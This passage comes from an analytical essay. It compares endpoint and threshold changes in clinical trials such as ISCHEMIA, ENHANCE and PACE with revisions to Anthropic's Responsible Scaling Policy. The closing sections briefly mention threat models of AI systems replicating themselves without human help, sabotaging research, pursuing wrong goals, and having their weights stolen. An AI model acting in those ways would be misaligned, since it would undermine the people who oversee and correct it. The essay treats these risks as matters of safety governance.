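| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Primary endpoint named in the paper | 23 | 25 |

A fall this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0005). ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from then on investigators had to declare their endpoints before they published. Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If the investigators had been free to choose which endpoint to report, the later success rate might therefore have been close to the earlier one.

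Kaplan and Irvin do not mention that one of their 17 early successes supports this explanation. They list the Physicians' Health Study as a success on heart attacks, but according to Evans its primary endpoint was death from any cause. Seven of the early papers named no primary endpoint, yet their table gives one for every trial. Some of the early successes may be successes only on the endpoint that the paper emphasised.

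Several other explanations for the lower success rate fit the data badly. Placebos were used in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so the later treatments were not being compared with stronger alternatives. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made results more favourable, if anything. Better-run trials would detect more real benefits because their estimates would be more precise. Unpublished failures cannot explain the lower rate, because hiding them would have raised it.

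Other changes are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible explanation. NHLBI also took more control. It was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The questions may also have become harder. The early trials include tests of beta-blockers after a heart attack and of treatment for high blood pressure, while several later ones tested vitamins or more intensive versions of existing care.

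About half of the early trials used a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. This change does not account for the fall in the success rate, because the rate also fell among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over the same years. The last of the early trials was published in 1996 and the first of the later ones in 2000, so the success rate could have started to fall before the registry existed. "Registered" here also means registered before publication. NHLBI had begun funding 18 of the 25 later trials before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Declaring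 an endpoint partway through a trial may have been enough to hold the investigators to it, or something else may already have been reducing the success rate.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the fall, and that their results may not apply to other funders. The 8% success rate seems unusually low, since *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin overstate the effect of registration when they write that it "essentially eliminated" the chance to adjust hypotheses and endpoints afterwards, because Jones and colleagues found mismatched primary outcomes in about a third of registered trials.

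### Giving reviewers the registered endpoint

Registration gives journals a record to check papers against, but many reviewers don't use it. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed trial authors and journal reviewers. Of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a paper on a trial in the previous two years, only 34% had looked at the registry entry. Among those who found discrepancies, 89% said they had mentioned them in their comments, and 20% had advised the editor not to accept the paper. The true figures could well be lower, since only 37.5% of the people invited gave usable answers and reviewers were reporting their own behavior.

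Respondents disagreed about who should compare the paper with the registry, with 31% choosing the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. Thirteen reviewers had not checked the registry because they assumed the journal already had. About half of those who thought reviewers should do the checking said it would help to receive a list of the registered information with the manuscript.

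Christopher Jones, who had led the review of 27 audits, tested almost exactly that in a randomised trial called PRE-REPORT. Jones, Adams and colleagues describe its stepped-wedge design in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Every journal started without the intervention and adopted it at a randomly assigned point. Thirteen medical journals took part between November 2018 and October 2019. After a journal adopted the intervention, its reviewers received a data sheet showing whether and when the trial was registered, when enrolment began and the primary outcome registered at that time. Editors could see the sheet too. The reviewers did not know that a study was under way, so they had no reason to review more carefully because of it.

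The journals received 419 eligible manuscripts and published 173. Two assessors, who did not know which papers had come with a data sheet, judged whether each published primary outcome matched one that the researchers had clearly defined and registered before enrolment. The outcomes matched in 40 of 105 papers without the sheet (38%) and 27 of 68 with it (40%). These raw percentages partly reflect differences between journals and the time of year. In the study's statistical model, the estimated effect of the sheet was minus 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from minus 27 to plus 15. The sheet could therefore have improved matching modestly or worsened it considerably.

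This was a demanding test of the data sheet, because revision could not have fixed many of the papers. Of the 173 published trials, 49 had been registered late and seven not at all, so a reviewer could only have advised the journal to reject them. There was still plenty of room for improvement among the 117 trials registered on time, since only 67 of them passed. The others had either published a different outcome or registered one too vaguely to compare.

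*Discrepancy review* points out that reviewers and editors could decide what to do with the information. Neither had to raise a mismatch with the authors or hold a paper back until the authors explained it. PRE-REPORT is therefore fairly good evidence that giving reviewers and editors the registered endpoint, without requiring them to act on it, has little effect. It had no group of journals with such a requirement, so it cannot show that one would have worked. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) likewise limit their conclusion to the intervention "as implemented here".

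### Assigning someone to check

*Discrepancy review*, a 2022 feasibility study, gave two journals an extra reviewer whose only task was to compare each manuscript with its registration and send the authors an itemised list of differences to correct or disclose. The journals sent 21 manuscripts for this review, mostly about nicotine and tobacco, and 12 were later published. Those 12 had received 59 comments. The authors fully addressed 31, partly addressed 10 and ignored 17. Three papers accounted for 13 of the ignored comments, in one case probably because of an editorial misunderstanding.

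The study had no control group, so some authors might have made the same corrections anyway. It also provides little evidence about primary endpoints, because only two of the published papers were the main report of a clinical trial. Neither had a discrepancy in its primary outcome, but both still had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome after the extra review.

The study is more informative about how long checking takes and how willing journals are to take part. The team's first checklist covered 18 aspects of each study and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial. Registrations turned out to be too imprecise for such a detailed comparison, so the team replaced it with eight guiding questions, which took 28 minutes. Of the 18 journals the team approached, five agreed to take part and only two sent any manuscripts. One of those two had a team member as its editor-in-chief.

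Other randomised trials of editorial help have aimed at complete reporting, which does not rule out switching, because a paper can fully describe a switched endpoint. In the two trials in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, reviewers received an email reminding them of ten important items that are often poorly reported, taken from CONSORT in one trial and SPIRIT in the other. Journals must also identify which papers are trials before they can check them all, and this proved difficult in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, which tested an online tool for authors revising their papers. It had to exclude 39% of its 324 manuscripts, most often because they were not reports of randomised trials.

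### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a paper before anyone can know the results. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If the plan passes peer review, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever it finds, provided that the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes to the plan can only be minor and need the editor's approval. This is in effect an amendment procedure run by the journal. Researchers can still add unplanned analyses, and reviewers check that the finished paper clearly separates them from the planned ones (Nosek 2022, *NSF Science of Science Proposal*). The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

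Registered Reports support their hypotheses less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports from psychology, health and related fields to two ordinary papers, and also found less support for hypotheses in the Registered Reports. In a small subset, 12 of each type, she looked for signs that researchers had written hypotheses after seeing the results, and found them in some of the ordinary papers but none of the Registered Reports.

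Registered Reports do not seem to be lower in quality than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. They judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative.

Researchers choose the format, which weakens all these comparisons. Those who doubt a hypothesis gain the most from a promise to publish whatever the result, and may save safer ideas for ordinary papers. Careful researchers may also be more willing to have their plans reviewed. Either tendency would produce a difference even if the format changed nobody's behaviour. In the rating study, half of the pairs shared an author or a journal. This reduces the second problem more than the first, because the same person can send a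 doubtful idea to one format and a promising one to the other.

Even if Registered Reports do reduce the share of positive results, less switching would not explain the whole reduction. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* reports that *Cortex* rejects about 90% of ordinary submissions, but only 10% of Registered Reports at the first stage and none at the second. If journals prefer positive results, ordinary papers will contain more of them even if no author changes a hypothesis. The gap between 96% and 44% in positive results therefore reflects both authors' changes to their results and journals' selection of papers.

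Randomisation would deal with the selection problem. Nosek proposed a randomised trial of the format in 2022, and HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* records a US National Science Foundation grant for it. The same grant supports *The Registered Revisions Project*, in which each participating journal runs a randomised trial of a related policy. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, is still inviting journals to join. In June 2026, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review of research on Registered Reports in psychology, described the evidence as limited.

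### Which remedies have the strongest evidence

PRE-REPORT has the best design, and it found no benefit from giving reviewers information. Among the remedies that may work, Registered Reports have the strongest support. Several comparisons agree, and the differences are large. The Registered Reports and the other papers also come from the same period, so a general change in the field cannot explain the differences. But most of this evidence comes from psychology, where a study can be much quicker and cheaper than a drug trial.

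Registration ranks next. The evidence that it reduces switching is one before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, which measured how often treatments succeeded and did not check directly for switched endpoints. Registration also has the well-established benefit of making most of the audits possible. Assigned checkers rank lower because no one has compared them with ordinary review, although the idea is plausible and would cost little. Letters after publication rank last, because COMPare's 58 letters led to one formal correction.

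The heart trials and the audits may conflict less than they seem to. NHLBI funded its trials and helped run most of the later ones, so investigators who wanted a different endpoint had a funder watching them. Many of the trials in the audits had only a registry entry that nobody was obliged to read. If that difference matters, registration works best when someone with power over the trial uses it. This would also fit the disappointing result of PRE-REPORT and the better results of Registered Reports, where an editor can refuse a change.

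That explanation is still a guess, because no trial has compared information alone with information plus a duty to act. *Discrepancy review* outlines a trial that would come close, by randomly assigning manuscripts to ordinary review or to review with an extra reviewer. Its best guess is that the extra reviewer would cut the share of papers with a primary outcome discrepancy from 33% to 10%, and 49 manuscripts in each group would be enough to detect a drop of that size.

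## Four trials that changed an endpoint or a threshold

Audits rarely show how an endpoint came to change, but four much-discussed trials left enough of a record to trace a change from the original plan to the result.

### ISCHEMIA and its contingency clause

Doctors can treat narrowed heart arteries by opening them with a stent or bypassing them in surgery. The ISCHEMIA trial tested whether patients with stable heart disease do better if doctors offer one of these procedures at the outset, or if they start with drugs and use one only if the drugs fail. *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) reported results for 5,179 patients in 37 countries. NHLBI, the US institute whose earlier heart trials Kaplan and Irvin studied, sponsored the trial. Each patient and their doctors knew which group the patient was in.

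In their grant application, the investigators proposed a primary endpoint with five parts: death from cardiovascular causes, heart attack, resuscitated cardiac arrest, and admission to hospital for heart failure or for unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. Before the trial began, they cut this to cardiovascular death and heart attack, with the approval of NHLBI and the data monitoring committee. The shorter endpoint counts only events that everyone agrees are serious. But such events are rarer, and a trial with too few events can miss a real difference.

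The January 2012 protocol therefore included a contingency plan, quoted in the trial's registry record (copy at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *International Study of Comparative Health Effectiveness With Medical and Invasive Approaches (ISCHEMIA)*). Partway through the trial, statisticians would project the final number of events from pooled data. If the trial's chance of detecting the expected benefit had fallen below 90%, its leaders would consider following patients longer, returning to the five-part endpoint, or taking the advice of an independent panel that had not seen results by treatment group.

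Recruitment was slow, and there were fewer events than expected. The investigators discussed the change at meetings in 2016, the panel met in May 2017, and NHLBI accepted its recommendation that June. According to estimates at the time, fewer than half of the trial's eventual endpoint events had occurred. Outsiders noticed only when the public registry entry changed in January 2018, seven months after the decision.

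Wise (2018), in *Stent trial researchers are accused of changing endpoints to suit results*, reported the accusation that the organisers had quietly changed the trial's endpoint. *'Faith Healing' and 'Subtraction Anxiety' in Unblinded Trials of Procedures* (2018) argued that a primary endpoint must stay fixed once the first patient joins. Correia and Rassi (2018), in *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, argued that the expanded endpoint could favour early procedures, because doctors decide whether chest pain warrants a hospital bed and may more readily admit a patient they know has had no stent. They also argued that pooled event rates allow a reasonable prediction of the main result. They saw the low event rate as a finding in itself, since patients who seldom have heart attacks have little to gain from a procedure meant to prevent them.

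The worry about hospital admissions was reasonable in an unblinded trial, and the contingency clause did not address it. The argument about pooled data is weaker. A low pooled rate limits how far apart the two groups' rates can be, but it does not show which group has the lower rate. David Maron, who led the trial with Judith Hochman, defended the process in an interview, *A conversation with Dr. David J. Maron* (Siranosian, 2022). He said his team had returned to its original endpoint after independent review, using a procedure it had written into the protocol. That is a good answer, but critics could not have checked it when they first saw the new registry entry. According to Correia and Rassi, the full 2012 protocol appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov only in February 2018.

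Maron and colleagues published results for both endpoints and for a version of the five-part endpoint that defined a heart attack differently.

| Endpoint | Early procedure, rate at 5 years | Drugs first, rate at 5 years | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 14.2% | 16.5% | −2.3 (−5.0 to 0.4) |
| Five-part | 16.4% | 18.2% | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.0) |
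| Five-part, secondary definition of heart attack | 21.2% | 19.0% | +2.2 (−0.7 to 5.2) |

The disputed change made almost no difference. The three extra components added only 80 patients to the count, 42 in the early-procedure group and 38 in the other, and early procedures looked slightly better under the old endpoint than under the new one. Patients in the early-procedure group had fewer admissions for unstable angina, as the critics had feared, but more for heart failure. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints*, a review, notes that the trial recorded relatively few cases of unstable angina.

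The cut-off used to define a heart attack affected the result more than the three disputed parts of the endpoint did. Stents and bypass surgery can injure the heart, and doctors detect the injury from substances that damaged muscle releases into the blood. The main definition required higher levels of these substances after a procedure than the secondary definition did. With the lower cut-off, 10.2% of the early-procedure group had an event within six months, compared with 3.7% of the other group, and the five-year estimate changed direction.

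### ACTT-1 in the first months of COVID-19

ACTT-1, the remdesivir trial from which Yarahmadi and colleagues developed their correction, changed its endpoint much faster. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes the successive versions of the endpoint. On 20 February 2020, the registry entry gave the primary outcome as patients' condition on day 15, measured on a seven-category severity scale. On 20 March, the scale grew to eight categories. Two days later, blinded statisticians recommended replacing the day-15 outcome with time to recovery, meaning the first day within about four weeks on which a patient reached one of the three mildest categories. Yarahmadi and colleagues date the change to April.

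The stated reason was that the illness seemed to last longer than expected. If many patients are still in hospital on day 15 whichever treatment they receive, a measurement on that day can miss the benefit of a drug that gets them home on day 20 instead of day 25. Counting days to recovery avoids guessing the right day in advance.

The timing could still raise doubts, because the trial enrolled patients from February to April and results were accumulating while its endpoint changed. On 29 April, less than six weeks after the statisticians' recommendation, the trial stopped because its monitoring board had concluded that remdesivir met the new endpoint. Nobody outside the trial could verify what its staff had noticed at the bedside, but the trial was double-blind and placebo-controlled, so such impressions were much less informative than they would have been in ISCHEMIA.

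The results under the old outcome also count against the suspicion. In the preliminary analysis described in *Treatment of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS)*, patients on remdesivir had 1.50 times the odds of being in a better category on the day-15 scale, the old outcome, compared with patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.91). On the new outcome, they took a median of 11 days to recover, compared with 15 on placebo, and recovered at 1.32 times the rate (1.12 to 1.55). A later analysis, cited in *Remdesivir in COVID-19*, put the medians at 10 and 15 days.

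Both preliminary intervals correspond to a test statistic of roughly 3.3, well above the strictest corrected threshold (2.37) in the simulated trial by Yarahmadi and colleagues. Correcting for the change would therefore probably not have altered the conclusion. The two results are not independent evidence, because patients who recover sooner also tend to be in better condition on day 15. Neither result settled whether remdesivir saves lives. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths within 14 days, and the trial's database contained only 81 deaths when the trial stopped.

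### ENHANCE and the endpoint that came back

ENHANCE tested Vytorin, a pill that combines the cholesterol drugs ezetimibe and simvastatin, against simvastatin alone. The trial's 720 patients had an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol. Its surrogate endpoint was the average change in artery wall thickness at three sites in the carotid arteries of the neck, according to Merck/Schering-Plough (2008), the joint venture that sold Vytorin. Simvastatin was available as a cheap generic, so a finding of no difference would weaken the case for the more expensive Vytorin.

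The last patient made a final visit in April 2006, according to Drug Store News, but the companies had not published any results 19 months later. They blamed the delay on the time it took to examine the measurements. On 16 November 2007, they assembled a panel of experts in imaging and statistics, and on 19 November they announced that the primary endpoint would now be the thickness at one site, the common carotid artery.

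The companies gave more than one reason for narrowing the endpoint. *ENHANCE data now expected March 2008* (The Pharma Letter, 2007) reported that the change was meant to speed up the results. *Stakes Remain High in Merck, Schering-Plough Drug Study* (2007), a press article reposted on Article & Journal Resources, added that the experts expected a single site to give a more valid measurement. Validity is a better reason than speed to change an endpoint after all the patients have finished the trial, but the companies could have sought the same advice before the trial began in 2002.

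The lead investigator, Dr Kastelein, was uneasy about how the companies had proceeded. He had agreed to the panel but learned of the new endpoint only after the panel had met. He said he and the sponsors had disagreed over the summer about how to handle difficulties with the data. He described these difficulties as common in such trials and said the design had anticipated them.

The new endpoint lasted about three weeks. On 11 December, the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation and asked the chief executives of Merck and Schering-Plough to explain the delay and the change of endpoint. The trial's late registration had also raised questions. The companies announced the same day that they would keep the original endpoint. The Pink Sheet's *Vytorin trial receives House scrutiny* reported that the company called the timing an "ironic coincidence" and said the trial was still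 blinded. FDAnews' *Merck/Schering-Plough Backpedals on Vytorin Trial Endpoint* (2007) observed that the reversal did little to end speculation about manipulated data.

The results came out on 14 January 2008. On the original endpoint, the artery wall had thickened by an average of 0.0111 mm with the combination and 0.0058 mm with simvastatin alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), according to the review *Impact of Medical Therapy on Atheroma Volume*. The committee's chairman, John Dingell, called the companies' conduct suspicious, and the companies replied that they had had the results for only two weeks, according to KFF Health News' *High-Cost Cholesterol Drug Combo Shows No Benefit Over Lower-Cost Generic Statin*.

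In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2008), Senator Charles Grassley argued that when two drugs perform equally well, the lack of a difference is apparent before anyone breaks the blind. This overstates the case, because pooled data look much the same whether the two groups differ slightly or not at all. Still, the companies could have learned something by comparing the pooled average with what they had hoped to see. If their staff also had each patient's cholesterol readings, they might have guessed who was taking the extra drug, just as white blood cell counts can reveal who is taking fingolimod. Grassley's explanation of how the companies could have inferred the result is not evidence that they did.

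The companies' change was less defensible than ISCHEMIA's, because they proposed a new endpoint after all the measurements had been taken, on the advice of a panel they had convened themselves. They could cite the statistical guideline E9, which allows blinded revisions of an analysis plan. Their prompt disclosure didn't make the decision any sounder, but it did let critics object in time. They told the public after three days, while ISCHEMIA's organisers took seven months.

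### PACE and the lowered bar for recovery

In PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, the investigators kept their questionnaires but changed the scores that counted as success, whereas the other three disputes were mainly about what to measure. This makes PACE the closest medical parallel to moving a capability threshold, where a developer might keep the same biology test but require a higher score before stronger safeguards apply.

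PACE assigned 641 adults to four groups. All could see a specialist doctor. One group had only this medical care, while the other three also received cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise therapy (a supervised, gradual increase in activity) or a pacing therapy that taught patients to stay within their limits. Pacing did no better than medical care alone. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the main outcomes were their own ratings of fatigue and physical function.

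The protocol, published in 2007, made the primary outcome the share of patients who improved by a set amount on both ratings. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) reports that in May 2010, several months after data collection had ended, the investigators replaced this share with the average scores on the two scales. Their main paper, published in 2011, also gave a share of patients who had improved, but used an easier definition. For example, the protocol had required a physical function score of at least 75 out of 100 or a rise of at least 50%, whereas the 2011 paper required a rise of 8 points.

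A paper in 2013 then reported how many patients had recovered, a secondary outcome, after relaxing all four parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition of recovery | Protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, out of 100 | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Fatigue | Worse than before the illness on no more than 3 of 11 items | No more than 18 on a 33-point scale |
| Patient's rating of overall change | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
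| Diagnosis | No longer meets any of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets at least one of the trial's main entry conditions |

Patients needed a physical function score of 65 or less to enter the trial. Someone who joined with a score of 65 and finished with 60 had become worse but still passed this part of the test for recovery. *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, a critique of the evidence for these therapies, points out that the investigators had also raised the entry limit from 60 to 65, which left it above the recovery threshold. The last row of the table provided some protection, because a patient who still met all of the entry conditions could not count as recovered. But a patient whose other ratings had improved enough could count as recovered with a physical function score low enough for entry.

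Wilshire and colleagues obtained part of the trial's data through a freedom of information request and recalculated the results under the protocol's definitions.

| Outcome | Behavioural therapy | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, protocol definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Improved, published definition | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Recovered, protocol definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |
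| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant under the protocol's definition of recovery. Whether the differences in improvement were significant depends on how one corrects for multiple comparisons. The p-values were 0.015 for behavioural therapy and 0.010 for exercise. The protocol listed six planned comparisons, and dividing 0.05 by six gives a limit of about 0.008, which neither therapy meets. The later statistical analysis plan listed five, which gives a limit of 0.010 that exercise just meets.

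Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, defended the trial on behalf of its investigators. They consider it appropriate to correct for two comparisons, and both therapies meet the resulting significance threshold of 0.025. They also deny that the primary outcomes changed. They say the investigators changed only the scoring, on statistical advice, because a combined measure is hard to interpret and the new fatigue scoring was more sensitive. According to them, the trial's steering and data monitoring committees approved these changes before anyone analysed the data, and Britain's Health Research Authority has confirmed this. When they reanalysed the data with the original scoring, only one planned comparison was no longer statistically significant.

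Sharpe and colleagues note that no definition of recovery is generally accepted. They tried several, and recovery was more common with both therapies under each one. They prefer the easier definition because it gives rates closer to those in other studies and in their own clinics. They add that even under the strict definition, recovery was about twice as common with the two therapies as without them. That is roughly right if one averages the two therapies, but each group had about 160 patients, so the percentages represent about eleven and six people in the therapy groups and five in the group without them.

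In *Response*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) reply that a trial cannot correct earlier studies if its investigators loosen a definition until the results match theirs. They regard the protocol as a contract, to be broken only in very unusual circumstances, and accuse the trialists of treating it as a preliminary plan. They argue that a change needs a convincing scientific reason, even if a committee has approved it. The detailed analysis plan, *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise* (Walwyn, Potts and colleagues, 2013), appeared two years after the main results, which they consider too late for it to replace the protocol as a public commitment.

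The trialists have a stronger case on improvement than on recovery. The easier definition of improvement tripled or quadrupled the number of patients counted as improved in every group, but the gap between the therapies and medical care alone grew only from about 10 percentage points to about 15. Readers of either version would conclude that some patients rated themselves better after therapy, though they would perhaps disagree on how many. Whether those ratings reflected better health is a separate dispute, because patients who know which treatment they are getting may report what they expect to feel.

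The published claim about recovery depends much more on the new cut-offs, and this change is less well documented. The investigators have said that they changed the definition before the analysis, but Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence that the steering committee approved it. The new limit of 60 for physical function is close to the average score of patients with mild heart failure, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "recovered". The investigators had chosen the old limit, which may have been demanding, before they had any results.

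### Evans's questions put to the four trials

Evans asks what prompted a change, whether anyone had reviewed the trial's data, and who decided.

| Trial | What prompted the change | State of the data | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCHEMIA | Too few events in the trial's pooled data | Under half of the expected events; the panel saw no results by group | NHLBI, on the advice of an independent panel |
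| ACTT-1 | Outside evidence on how long the illness lasts | Patients still enrolling; trial blinded | The trial's leaders, after blinded statisticians recommended it |
| ENHANCE | Difficulties with the trial's own measurements | Complete but, according to the companies, still blinded | The sponsors, on the advice of a panel they had convened |
| PACE | Statistical advice and, for recovery, a new view of normal scores | Complete but, according to the investigators, not yet analysed | The investigators; committees approved the scoring of the primary outcomes |

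ACTT-1 does best on Evans's questions. ISCHEMIA does badly on the first, because its own data prompted the change, but this matters less than it would in most trials. The protocol had named both the trigger and the replacement endpoint before the first patient joined, so the panel could not choose an endpoint to suit the results. ISCHEMIA suggests adding a question that Evans does not ask, which is whether the replacement was written down in advance. In ENHANCE and PACE, people with a stake in the result chose the new definitions after the last measurements had been taken.

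ISCHEMIA shows that investigators can plan for a change of endpoint in a large trial and then follow the plan. PACE shows that relaxing a cut-off can more than triple a success rate and make a non-significant difference significant. But single cases can't show how often such things happen, and these trials are unlikely to be typical, since they became well known partly because people argued about them.

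The final results also cannot show whether a decision was sound when people made it. ISCHEMIA's two endpoints happened to agree, but the panel could not have known that they would, and its reasoning would have been no worse if they had disagreed. Motives are even harder to establish, because an honest company with poor images and a dishonest one with a disappointing drug might both have acted as ENHANCE's sponsors did.

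Readers can see how much a change mattered if investigators publish the results under both definitions. ISCHEMIA's investigators did this in their main paper. PACE's investigators posted the improvement rates under the original definition on a university website in 2016, five years after their main paper and shortly after they were told to release the data.

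## How AI developers have changed their thresholds

COMPare's auditors checked each trial's paper against its plan and listed the differences. Anyone can do the same with a frontier safety framework if the developer keeps old versions available, and Anthropic keeps all of its versions online. For five of its eight updates, Anthropic also links a redline, a copy that marks every change. As of May 2026, version 3.0, the largest rewrite, had no redline. The board approval procedure has stayed the same since at least May 2025, so the updates differ mainly in wording, timing and stated reasons.

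### From fixed tests to an argued case

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. If a model reached the threshold, stronger safeguards were automatically required. In October 2024, version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic declared this loosening and explained in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that, at the levels it had first considered, such abilities did not call for the stronger safeguards.

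Version 2.0 also dropped prespecified tests. Staff now had to use whatever evidence they thought best to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those difficulties are real, but the change left the threshold with the same weakness as a trial endpoint such as "CD4 count", because the people who see the results also choose how to interpret them.

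At the same time, Anthropic reported that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending it, though the old wording could be read as requiring an amendment. A trial sponsor would record both as protocol deviations. Version 2.0 addressed the late testing by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

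Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, mostly added thresholds. Anthropic added one for models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for automating AI research into two levels. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it developed models that needed the current level. Anthropic thought this promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would soon have applied, since Anthropic released its first model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, less than two months later.

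### A footnote changed eight days before it mattered

ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Until May 2025, the only insiders whom Anthropic explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

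Anthropic argued that theft of a model by staff added little to the dangers from weapons and automated research. It said that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around the model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. Its main worry about automated research was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft.

That reasoning may well be right, but the timing was awkward. Version 2.2 states that all of Anthropic's models at the time needed only the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. On 22 May, eight days after it took effect, the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 had left the capability threshold unchanged but made the safeguards it triggered easier to satisfy. By then the company was well placed to know which parts of the standard would be hard to meet. As with ENHANCE, prompt disclosure allowed outsiders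 to object but did not make the decision independent.

### The research threshold that became hard to rule out

A model would reach AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds, if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If one did, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

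On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed AI R&D-4. This left one research threshold, based on the higher of the previous two, and the company later reworded it twice.

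| Version and date | What meets the research threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower level (14 May 2025) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| 2.2, higher level (14 May 2025) | One year of progress, observed or projected, equals two average years from 2018–2024 | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states; probably an affirmative case |
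| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A list of company projects; stronger measures become recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Models could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or progress is double the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help | As in 3.0 |

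The removal had less short-term effect because Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. These reports partly overlap with an affirmative case, but version 3.0 removed the requirement for an affirmative case when it looked most likely to apply.

Version 3.0 also removed the calculation behind the surviving threshold, which is two years of progress in one. Version 2.2 had estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and that refinements after training contributed another threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a thousandfold gain. The threefold figure was an informal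 guess, which made the total less exact than it looked, but outsiders could have disputed the calculation.

The same rewrite changed other thresholds, including the one for advanced weapons. The old threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model met it if it could substantially help a state programme. The new one covered only chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy does not explain why radiological and nuclear risks were dropped. They suggest the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

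### The arguments over version 3.0

Most of the public argument was about pausing. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it would "pause training" if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. If it could not reduce the risk from an existing model any other way, it would withdraw the model or even delete the weights. Version 3.0 removed these commitments.

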